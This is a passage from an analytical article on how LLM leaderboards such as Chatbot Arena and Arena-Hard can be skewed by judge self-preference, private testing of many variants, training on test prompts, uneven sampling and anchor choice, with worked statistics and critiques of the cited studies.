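Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers below its rivals', but still higher than the other judges ranked them. Claude Opus 5's ranking of its own answers looks only moderately higher than the other judges' ranking, but they already placed it second on average, so the difference could hardly have been larger.

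Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the other judges could be wrong about any one model. But it would be odd if all eight models rated their own answers accurately and misjudged each other's.

Comparisons with human annotators give similar results for older models. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a judge and a related model. In nine, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5 to 11 percentage points, relative to human annotators and unrelated judges. An increase in win rate from 50% to 60% corresponds to about 70 points on Arena's scale. But GPT-4o-mini, which favoured its own answers by 10 percentage points, disfavoured those of GPT-4, a related model, by 7. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that could barely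 distinguish good work from bad.

In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four language models judge 8,000 blind comparisons between definitions from five established dictionaries and definitions from the same four models. The judges chose the first definition 65.7% of the time, and self-preference was as high as 73.3 percentage points for one judge. The models' definitions were shorter than the dictionaries', so a preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the self-preference. The task has no answer key to show how much of it reflected better definitions.

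### What verdicts alone can't show

Swapping the order of two answers reveals a judge's position bias, even when no one knows which answer is better. Self-preference is harder to detect, because a judge may favor its own answers out of bias, because they are better, or both.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which two companies each have one contestant and one judge, and both judges split their verdicts evenly. The contestants may be equal and the judges fair. Alternatively, the first company's contestant may be better by one unit of log-odds, enough to win 73% of battles before a fair judge, while the first company's judge is biased against its own company's model and the second company's judge is biased in favour of its own. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts could not show which is correct.

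A judge from a third company with no model in the comparison can distinguish between these explanations, but only if it is neutral between the two models. Adding more judges cannot reveal a bias they all share. If every judge overrates confident answers, the verdicts look the same as they would if confident answers were better, so detecting the bias requires evidence other than the verdicts.

The estimate of 0.411 from Katoch and colleagues may have this problem. They describe the verdicts as GPT-4's. If all of them came from that one judge, the data could not distinguish a bias towards OpenAI's models from those models being better, and the estimate would depend on the assumptions built into the fit. The correction also raised the scores of OpenAI's models, although removing a bias in their favour should have lowered them. The other terms may explain this, but it is a reason not to rely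 on the estimate.

### Excluding related judges

An obvious remedy is to bar a judge from any battle that involves a model from its own company. Barring it only from judging its own answers isn't enough. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, no judge saw its own answers, but every family's models still did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better with the judge from their family than with the other three judges.

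Excluding judges creates a problem because different battles then have different judges. If the judge for one group of models has a strong position bias, the leads within that group shrink more than the leads elsewhere, and the scores no longer share a scale. An operator who excludes judges therefore has a greater need for separate sensitivity and position terms for each judge. The choice of judges also affects which model wins. Awuni and colleagues found that removing one family from a balanced panel of four changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

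When Arena-Hard uses GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and an older GPT-4 as the anchor that every model is compared with, every battle includes a model from the judge's own family. If the judge favours that family, models from other companies are at a disadvantage against the anchor, while OpenAI's other models are not. To remove this bias, the operator has to replace either the judge or the anchor. A judge from a company with no model on the leaderboard would be best, but most companies that make strong judges also want their own models ranked.

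### Hidden names

Human voters in an arena have no answers of their own to favour. The nearest equivalent is loyalty to a company or a familiar chatbot, and hiding the models' names prevents most of it. Some voters may still recognise a model by its style, and a few may try to do so to rig the vote, but ordinary visitors have little reason to make the effort.

Hiding authors' names does much less when the judge is a language model. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of their questions and labelled each answer with its author's name, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places from 1.24. The judges had evidently been responding to something in the answers' text.

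A judge may favor its own answers without recognizing them, because the training that determines what a model is likely to write also shapes what it rates highly. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family as to other text. Controlling for this reduced judges' preference for their own family's answers by 61%. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove predictability causes the preference, because predictable text may also be better. A proper test would vary how predictable the answers are without changing their quality.

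If judges prefer their own answers because those answers are familiar, excluding judges made by the same company as the model being judged may not be enough either. Another company's answers could be as familiar to a judge as its own if it was trained on them.

People can have the same weakness. Someone who has used one chatbot every day for a year may like answers written in its style even without knowing which chatbot wrote them, so hiding the names would not remove this preference. Arena's term for models from the same company as a chat's earlier replies covers one such case. For other battles, Arena would have to know which chatbots its voters normally use, which it could find out by asking them.

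## Private testing, selective reporting and training on test data

Length, answer order and self-preference affect the outcome of individual battles. A developer can also rise on a leaderboard without influencing any battle, by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If the tests show the developer what people ask, it can train the next version on those prompts. In April 2025, researchers, most of them at a company that competes on Arena, argued that both practices were distorting its rankings. Arena disputed much of this and later changed some of its rules.

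### What the audit found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, the companies and labs that submit models. Arena removes unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them with a script that opened about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025 and asked both models who they were. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so these 5,864 battles should not have affected the scores.

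The script attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, based on their replies about who made them. It attributed 16 more to Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. None came from an academic lab. The counts are approximate because such replies can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental systems gave replies naming ChatGPT, and two of Meta's 27 models were identified from a single reply each. But Arena's published response did not dispute the number.

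Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose that they began the audit because one of those models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. Their stake is a good reason to check their interpretation, but it matters less for the count, which anyone with a browser could have repeated at the time.

### Llama 4

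Meta ran its tests shortly before it released the Llama 4 family in April 2025. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, but it reports that one provider ran 27 private tests and then made public a variant that reached second place.

That variant was an experimental version of a model called Maverick that people could not download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 battle results and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd according to the news site Skila AI. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little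 bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

A fall from 2nd to 32nd is too large to be explained by a lucky sample of votes. The two versions were different models, and voters did prefer the experimental one, so more votes would probably have confirmed its high rank. The experimental version was also one of the models that dropped when Arena adjusted for tone and emoji. Ranking only the version that people can use would fix this problem.

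### The simulation and the live tests

To estimate the gain from private testing, Singh and colleagues drew the true scores of N variants from a normal distribution centred on 1200 and recorded the highest, averaging over 100 repetitions for each N. The main text reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but an appendix reports a gain of 50 points from 20 variants for the same simulation.

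These figures can't both be right, because the gain grows with the number of variants. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires their true scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, quotes a gain of 100 points from 20 variants and correctly objects that the whole result depends on the choice of standard deviation. The simulation shows that testing more variants helps, but it can't show how much it helps on Arena.

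The researchers also ran two live tests. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the audit omitted the confidence intervals, which overlap. It gives the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 ± about 20, the latter two points higher than in the audit. The difference is about one standard error, which is what chance would produce.

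That doesn't refute the audit, though. Cohere could choose between two scores that differed by chance, and a company that published only the higher one would have gained four places without having a better model. A fairer criticism is that margins this wide suggest each copy received only about 600 to 1,200 votes. With the 3,000 votes that Arena then usually collected, the noise would have been roughly half as large.

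In the other test, two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If their margins of error were similar to those in the first test, the gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

### Arena's reply

LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. It said any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large labs submitted more because they develop more models. It added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had never tested privately before that year and submitted some of the nine to measure the effect for the audit, which weakens the comparison.

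LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not. A small lab could have read the published rules without learning that it was allowed to enter ten versions of its model.

LMArena estimated the size of the effect with its own simulation, starting from real Arena votes. In the simulation, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points, and this gain shrinks towards zero as users cast new votes. LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. In an earlier reaction quoted by The Decoder, LMArena had called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

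### The best of N noisy scores

Suppose a developer submits N identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest score. If each score has a standard error of s points, the published one is too high by an average of

s · e(N)

where e(N) is the expected largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 3,000 votes per copy, s is about 6.3 points by the rough formula for Arena's margins.

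| Copies tested | e(N) | Gain if s = 10 | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

The audit's appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 copies instead of 14.3 because it treats √(2 ln N), an upper bound on e(N), as the exact value. LMArena's figure of 11 points is a little lower than the formula's result, perhaps because of ties, which add less noise than wins and losses. If a third of votes are ties, the gain falls to about 11.6 points. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are therefore much closer than the argument over 100 points suggests.

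LMArena calls such gains minimal. An 11-point gain is small as a win rate, since it raises the lucky model's share of wins in an even contest from 50% to 51.6%. But it would have raised the tenth-ranked model in Arena's late November 2026 rankings to the third's score.

New votes dilute the luck in a winner's score gradually if Arena keeps the old ones. After 27 tests with 3,000 votes each, the winner's score would include 12.7 points of luck. Another 2,000 votes would reduce that to 7.6 points, or to zero on average if Arena discarded the old votes. The luck is therefore greatest at launch, when it helps a company most. Constantin notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings in their launch announcements.

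#### When the variants really differ

Variants normally differ in more than luck. If their true scores have a standard deviation of t points, the highest-scoring variant appears to lead the average one by

e(N) · √(t² + s²)

and a share t² / (t² + s²) of that lead is real. The audit's appendix uses t = 20 as an example. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner then appears to lead the average variant by 42 points. About 38 of these are real and 4 are luck. (Luck contributes less than it does among identical copies because a variant that is truly better usually wins.) The actual spread among Meta's or Google's variants is not public, so no outsider can do this calculation for them.

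Arena's technical note says that choosing the truly better variant is "not a problem", whereas Singh and colleagues count the whole gain from that choice as bias. Either view can be right, depending on what the score is used for. Suppose company A tests 27 variants that average 1480 points, and the best has a true score of 1518. Company B enters a single model that scores 1500. A user who wants the model that voters prefer should choose A's. Someone comparing the companies' research would be wrong to conclude that A usually builds better models, because B might also have found a better one with 27 tries.

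The 38 points also don't show why voters prefer the winner. Its answers may be more useful, or they may be more cheerful and use more emoji. New votes can't separate these explanations, because new voters have the same tastes as the old ones. Separating them requires adjusting for style or using evidence other than votes.

### Arena's rules now

In its policy of 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) introduced a "provisional" warning label for scores. It applied the label only if more than 10 models had been tested privately in parallel, and removed it after 2,000 fresh votes. A provider could therefore pick the best of ten variants and gain nearly 10 points by luck without any warning. Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" whenever the model competed anonymously before its release, whether or not the provider tested others.

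Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 still lets every provider test multiple variants of an unreleased model, subject to capacity. Arena sets no numerical limit, shares the results privately, and lets the provider withdraw a variant before testing ends. It publishes scores only for variants the provider releases. Arena therefore still allows the practice criticized in the audit, though its rules now describe it openly and every provider can use it.

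A preliminary score stays preliminary until there are "enough" fresh votes. The policy gives no number and does not specify whether votes cast before the release still count. Arena has discarded early votes at least once. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July, without giving a reason in its changelog.

The rules are stricter about the Llama 4 problem. A provider can put a model on the leaderboard that is available only on Arena, but it must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. A provider also can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

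Arena could still publish the number of private variants next to each score. Readers could then estimate how much luck raised the score, and developers would not have to reveal how the variants differed. Some of the companies Arena ranks are also its customers, so it would also help if outsiders could see which of them test the most.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Private tests also give developers data. Arena sends prompts to a model through an API, and a company that runs its own API sees every prompt its model receives. If another firm hosted the model, the developer had to rely on public data or ask Arena, which at the time of the audit shared 20% of the data on a developer's own models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

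Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Private variants were only one cause of this imbalance, as Arena also showed some companies' models more often and retired open models sooner. LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models had only 8.8%, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because Singh and colleagues count models with fully open-source licences as a separate group with 8.9% of the data, and the two groups add up to 38.6%.

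Old prompts are useful because users repeat their own prompts and each other's. Cohere received 197,217 single-question conversations from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated about 20% of a month's prompts on average. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word.

#### The training experiment

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times to test what a developer could gain from this data. Each run had 1,300 steps of 128 examples, and the runs differed only in the share of examples from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, mathematics, code and multilingual data. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many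 academic subjects.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The "112%" gain in the audit's abstract is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. On Arena's point scale, that increase would equal about 204 points.

LMArena objected that Arena-Hard involves no human votes, so the experiment does not show gains on Arena itself. The experiment indeed provides no direct evidence of such gains, but Singh and colleagues had already cited the 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings that Arena's own team advertised for Arena-Hard. However, a correlation measured across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on data much like the test. The researchers could have settled the question by also entering the three models on Arena and collecting votes.

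The experiment also can't separate overfitting from useful learning. MMLU scores stayed flat, so the extra Arena examples didn't improve the model's academic knowledge. But people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and training on real conversations might well teach a model to answer real questions better. It might equally teach the model the length and formatting that GPT-4o rates highly. Training a model on the same amount of chat data from another site, and scoring both models with and without style control, would help distinguish the two effects.

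### Private runs on a judge leaderboard

Cohere's experiment is direct evidence about judge leaderboards, whatever it shows about Arena, and the same practices are easier there. If the prompts are public, a developer can download them, run the judge on every version of its model and submit only the one that scores best. At about $20 a run, testing 50 versions on Arena-Hard would cost about $1,000. The operator of a judge leaderboard sees only the final entry, whereas Arena has a record of every private test on its site. A developer can also train on the test prompts, or use the judge's verdicts as the reward in training, and so fit its model to the test much more closely than Cohere did in its experiment.

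Luck works differently too. On Arena, new votes usually bring new prompts. On Arena-Hard, every version answers the same 500, and some versions will happen to suit those prompts better than others. Running the judge again doesn't remove this kind of luck, because the same prompts favour the same version again. Using the same prompts does have one advantage, which is that a set that is unusually hard for every version gives none of them a lead. If the errors in the versions' scores have a correlation of r, the best of N looks too good by

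s · √(1 − r) · e(N)

With 500 prompts, s is roughly 15 points. If the correlation r were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) treats the correlation in Arena as close to zero, where each hidden variant requires the largest correction.

Readers can rarely apply such a correction, because they don't know N. The same study audited 394 leaderboard claims and had no complete log of private candidates for any of them. Public records helped little, since submitters named the model theirs was based on in only 16.2% of requests.

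#### Which remedies carry over

Singh and colleagues mainly recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants. Arena could enforce this because it runs the tests. When prompts are public, developers can run the tests themselves, so an operator has to trust them to report their own failures. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a leaderboard based on cryptographic commitments, which let a developer fix an entry in advance so that nobody can alter it later. Its claim that this design eliminates selective submission is too strong, because a commitment covers only what a developer enters, and the developer could still test 50 versions privately before choosing one to enter.

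A limit on private variants has the same weakness. On Arena, a limit of three would reduce the gain from luck from 12.7 points, with 27 variants, to 5.4. The limit would have to cover everything a provider tests before a launch, since a provider limited to three variants at a time could still choose the best of 27 after nine rounds. The audit suggests three at a time in its summary but a limit per launch in its detailed recommendations. Providers may also enter many models for other reasons. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that a model with no chance of coming first overall can still win a narrower ranking, such as one for open-weight models. On a judge leaderboard, a limit works only if developers can't run the test themselves.

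Fresh prompts are the remedy that carries over best, because they work on a judge leaderboard much as fresh votes do on Arena. The operator closes entries, collects new prompts in the same way as before, and scores every model on them. Models then no longer benefit from having happened to suit the old prompts, and they lose most of the benefit of memorising them. A version that suits the judge's preferences keeps its advantage, just as one that suits voters' preferences does when fresh votes are collected. Every model also has to be tested again, which costs about $2,000 for 100 models on Arena-Hard, and some older models may no longer be available.

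Keeping the prompts secret seems cheaper because the operator can reuse them. This can work for open-weight models, which the operator can run on its own computers. But a company that serves its model through its own API receives every secret prompt during the first test, as it does on Arena. Even if the prompts never leak, a developer with unlimited entries can keep submitting versions until one scores well by luck. A secret test set therefore also needs a limit on entries, and the operator should replace any prompts a company has received through its API before testing that company's next model.

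## Which models are compared, and how often

Even if nobody tests privately or trains on the prompts, a leaderboard's scores depend on which prompts are used, which two models answer each prompt, and how many battles each pair gets. The operator of a judge leaderboard controls all three, but Arena controls only the pairs and the number of battles because its users write the prompts.

Arena's nine million votes are spread over hundreds of models and many categories, which leaves relatively few for each model in each category. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, note that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have held any rank from 1st to 29th.

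### Arena's rule for choosing pairs

Chiang and colleagues describe a form of active sampling, which means choosing the next pair so that uncertainty falls fastest. For each pair of models, the rule computes

√(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes on that pair so far, and V is the variance of those votes. The standard error of the pair's win rate is √(V / n), and the whole expression is how much one more vote would reduce that error. The site draws the next pair at random, with probability proportional to this reduction, so any pair can be drawn.

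If one model beats the other with probability p, a single vote has a variance of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for equal models and 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time. Three pairs would then compare like this:

| Pair | Votes so far | Standard error of win rate | Relative chance of being next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal models | 100 | 5.0 points | 8.0 |
| 90% favourite | 100 | 3.0 points | 4.8 |
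| Equal models | 400 | 2.5 points | 1.0 |

A pair's chance of being chosen for comparison depends most on how many votes it already has. With four times as many votes, a pair is one-eighth as likely to be chosen, while a pair in which one model wins 90% of the time is only 40% less likely to be chosen than an evenly matched pair.

Close pairs also help more with Bradley–Terry scores, for a slightly different reason. A win by a 90% favourite reveals little. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information one battle gives about the difference between two scores is again p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an equal pair and 0.09 for a pair with a 90% favourite. After 400 battles, the margin of error on the difference is about 34 points for the equal pair and 57 for the lopsided one. The lopsided pair would need 2.8 times as many battles to reach the same margin of error as the equal pair.

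But a 90% favourite leads by 382 points, and few pairs near the top of a leaderboard are that far apart. At a 100-point lead a battle still carries 0.23 units, so random pairing wastes little. Chiang and colleagues' own test supports this. They fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and simulated new votes from those scores. To estimate win rates for every pair to a given precision, random sampling needed 54% more votes than active sampling (6,800 against 4,400). To estimate the scores, which the leaderboard shows, it needed only 5% more (17,200 against 16,400).

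### What Arena does in practice

Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena was using its own rule, and urged it to do so. In the battles their script collected in early 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in 34% of a day's battles. The highest rate for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

Each of these rates comes from a single day with 100 to 152 recorded battles. OpenAI's is 34 of 100, on the day after it released GPT-4.5. Google's is 52 of 152, for an unreleased model, and Reka's is 5 of 151. Chance can't explain the tenfold gap between OpenAI and Reka, since their 95% intervals are about 25% to 44% and 1% to 8%. But each figure is a company's highest rate over all its models and days, and Google and OpenAI had far more models, which gave them more opportunities for a high rate. Older models from large companies also appeared rarely, and Claude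 3 Opus, for example, never exceeded 1.7% on the days counted.

Each battle has two models, so if 60 models were active and Arena treated them equally, each would appear in 3.3% of battles. Reka's rate is close to that, but the 34% rate needs explaining.

LMArena says it shows some models more often because users want it to. In a post for its second anniversary, it wrote that visitors kept asking for frequent access to the best models and early access to new ones. In its reply to the audit, it added that it shows the best models more often whichever company made them. The policy it published in May 2025 gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until the model had 3,000 votes, then 1, and gave models in the top ten a weight of 3. Those weights would produce a fivefold gap, not a tenfold one.

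Favouring new models is close to what active sampling would do, because they have the fewest votes. Favouring the top ten is harder to justify statistically. In the late November 2026 table, Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,109 votes and Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255. By the rough formula for Arena's margins, another 1,000 votes would narrow Carbon's margin by one point and Opus's by about a hundredth of a point. But Arena needs visitors, and people who get two weak answers may not come back.

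Under the current policy, Arena "typically" samples public models uniformly, with more battles for new and leading ones. It also guarantees that at least 20% of battles are between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased model that readers can't see in the table.

### When uneven sampling changes the scores

If the Bradley–Terry model is right and the mix of prompts stays the same, uneven sampling makes some scores less precise but doesn't make them too high or too low on average. Out of 10,000 battles, a model that appears in 34% has a margin of error of about 12 points, and one that appears in 3.3% has a margin of about 37.

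When a model's results depend on its opponent in ways that one score can't describe, its rank can depend on which opponents it meets most often. Suppose A beats C in 70% of battles and D in 50%, while B beats each of them in 60%. If A and B meet C and D equally often, A and B tie. If both play 80% of their battles against C, A wins 66% of its battles to B's 60% and ranks higher. If both play 80% against D, A wins only 54% and ranks lower. The voters' preferences are the same in all three cases, and more votes would only make each ranking look more certain. Sargent and colleagues make the general point that when the statistical model doesn't fit, different sampling policies can give different rankings even with unlimited data.

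The usual fix is to weight each vote by one over the probability that its pair was chosen. In the example, votes from battles against C are four times as common, so each counts a quarter as much, and A and B tie again. Chiang and colleagues included this weighting in their method. Arena's current policy says the weighting lets scores "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities.

That is true only within limits. Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a few votes on rare pairs end up counting for a lot. If 90% of votes fall on half of the pairs, the estimated average win rate over all pairs is as imprecise as it would be with only 36% as many votes, spread evenly. Weighting also can't help with pairs that are never compared, because they have no votes. Sargent and colleagues prove that an operator who fills gaps with a judge's predictions still has to keep some random sampling,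 unless the judge predicts human preferences perfectly.

### Retired models

In the extreme case, a model is retired and its probability of appearing drops to zero. In spring 2025, Arena's code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, most of them without any announcement. This happened to 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones. Most old models have to be retired eventually, so the lack of announcements is more worrying than the number of models affected. Arena has since published a list of retirements.

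Retiring models does harm because the prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

Suppose two models, Old and New, are equally good at everything, and an arena compares each of them only with a third model, Link. Each beats Link on 40% of essay prompts and 70% of coding prompts. In the first year, 80% of prompts are essays and 20% are coding, so Old beats Link 46% of the time. The arena then removes Old. In the second year, the proportions are reversed, and New beats Link 64% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit puts New 128 points above Old, although the two are equally good.

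If Old had stayed and met both New and Link equally often in the second year, the gap would shrink to about 25 points but not disappear, because Old's score would still include its votes from the essay year. So changing prompts can also distort the ranking of models that are still active, if some have been on the board much longer than others. Weighting by pair doesn't fix this, because the distortion comes from the prompts.

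Singh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four. They chose rather extreme abilities (one model beat another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other), so the simulation is weak evidence of how large the effect is on Arena.

They also warn that retiring models could split the leaderboard into groups with no battles between them. The data then couldn't rank models in one group against models in another. If only a few battles connect the groups, the scores are still unbiased under the Bradley–Terry model, but errors accumulate along the chain of comparisons. If each link is a pair of evenly matched models with 400 battles, the margin of error is 34 points over one link and 68 over four. Singh and colleagues show that such a split could happen, but not that it ever happened on Arena.

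A better way to correct for changing prompts is to weight the votes by prompt type as well. Reweighting Old's first-year votes to 20% essays and 80% coding would give it a 64% win rate against Link, the same as New's. This works for both votes and verdicts if the old model answered some prompts of each type.

### Choosing an anchor

The operator of a leaderboard that uses a language-model judge can run any comparison at any time, even between two models that were retired years ago, as long as it has kept their answers. Most operators nevertheless compare each model only with the same anchor model.

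*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* tests how much the anchor matters. Five judges compared every pair among 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, about 173,000 comparisons per judge. The researchers then pretended that each model in turn had been the anchor and ranked the models from that anchor's 16,500 comparisons alone. These are some of the rank correlations (Kendall's tau) with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

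| Anchor | With the judge's all-pairs ranking | With Arena's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

With Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, 5 of the 231 pairs of models are in the opposite order from the all-pairs ranking, compared with 21 when o3 is the anchor. The strongest model, o3, made the worst anchor on both measures, and weak models such as Llama 4 Maverick also did badly.

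Middling models make better anchors because comparing two models with an anchor separates them only if they get different results. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts did not help rank the others. Across all prompts, two models got different verdicts 45% of the time with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini. If two equal models each beat the anchor with probability p, and ties don't occur, their verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for an anchor that wins half the time and 18% for one that wins or loses 90% of the time. The same arithmetic favours close pairs on Arena.

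Qwen3 235B was among the worst anchors for reproducing the judge's own ranking but among the best for matching Arena's. The all-pairs ranking had a correlation of only 0.495 with Arena's, and the rankings from six of the 22 anchors had a higher correlation with a tenth of the comparisons. These results give an operator who wants to match human voters little guidance beyond avoiding o3 as an anchor. Comparing every pair measures the judge's preferences more faithfully, but those preferences evidently differ from the voters'.

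Still, the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Across the five judges, the correlation between the all-pairs ranking and Arena's ranged from 0.33 to 0.51, a difference of 0.18. For a single judge, switching the anchor changed the correlation by 0.18 to 0.31.

The study recommends checking candidate anchors on a small sample, and ten prompts were usually enough to spot the bad ones. Even a good anchor eventually has to be replaced, because as models improve, more of them beat it on nearly every prompt. The operator then has to judge every model again against the new anchor.

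### Is an anchor worth it?

The study also calculated how many informative verdicts it takes to show that one model is better than another when it wins 55% of the time, a lead of about 35 points. The answer is 617, for a one-sided test that detects the difference 80% of the time. From that figure one can work out what different designs would cost on a leaderboard of 20 closely matched models, if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the battles are independent:

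| Design | Verdicts needed |
| --- | --- |
| Every pair, each tested separately | 117,000 |
| One anchor that wins 90% of battles | 69,000 |
| One anchor level with the other models | 25,000 |
| Every pair, with all verdicts pooled in one Bradley–Terry fit | 12,000 |

The last design needs only about 62 verdicts per pair, because each model's comparisons with the other 18 also help to rank it. So the usual argument for anchors, that comparing every pair takes too many verdicts, holds only if every pair has to be compared on every prompt. An operator could draw a few random pairs for each prompt and get the same precision with half as many verdicts as even a perfect anchor would need. The practical advantage of anchors is that a developer can score a new model without re-evaluating anyone else's.

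#### Tournaments

*Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the anchor with a knockout tournament. For each prompt, the models enter a random bracket, the judge picks a winner in each match, and the winners advance. A Bradley–Terry fit on all the matches then gives the ranking. The tournament needs only slightly fewer verdicts than comparison against an anchor (9,000 rather than 9,500 for 19 models and 500 prompts), but it distributes them differently. The strongest models play up to five matches per prompt and the weakest often only one, so the scores are most precise near the top.

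These are the correlations (Spearman's rho) with Arena's ranking, on 500 Arena-Hard prompts:

| Judge | Fixed anchor | Tournament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.756 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.592 | 0.552 |

Tournaments usually do better than comparisons with an anchor, but only slightly with the best judges, and they do worse with the two smallest judges and with GPT-4o on 250 prompts. Son and colleagues' claim that tournaments consistently do better is therefore too strong. The anchor was GPT-4-0314, and a better one might have closed the gap.

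Tournaments have a weakness that the paper doesn't address. Each model writes one answer per prompt, so a weak model that reaches the final has probably written an unusually good answer to that prompt. The same answer then does better in the final than the model's general ability would predict. The Bradley–Terry fit treats that result as ordinary evidence that the finalists are close in ability, which should pull the scores together somewhat.

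#### Choosing pairs and prompts together

A more flexible approach is to stop each comparison as soon as the answer is clear. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) ranks models with a sorting algorithm and treats each comparison as a series of bets. Each model has a running total that starts at 1. If the method expects a 75% win rate, a judgment for a model multiplies its total by 1.5 and a judgment against it by 0.5. When one total reaches 20, the method declares that model better, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. By the paper's formula, this takes about 23 judgments for a model that wins 75% of the time and about 800 for one that wins 54.3%, a 30-point rating lead.

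The method also chooses the prompts. It favors prompts that a language model predicts will bring out a clear preference, then weights each result to correct for this selection, so it still estimates the win rate on the original mix of prompts. Arena-Hard also selects revealing prompts but doesn't reweight the results, so its scores describe performance on hard prompts. Poor predictions waste judgments but don't raise the risk of a wrong verdict. In experiments on several datasets, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues produced accurate rankings with 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

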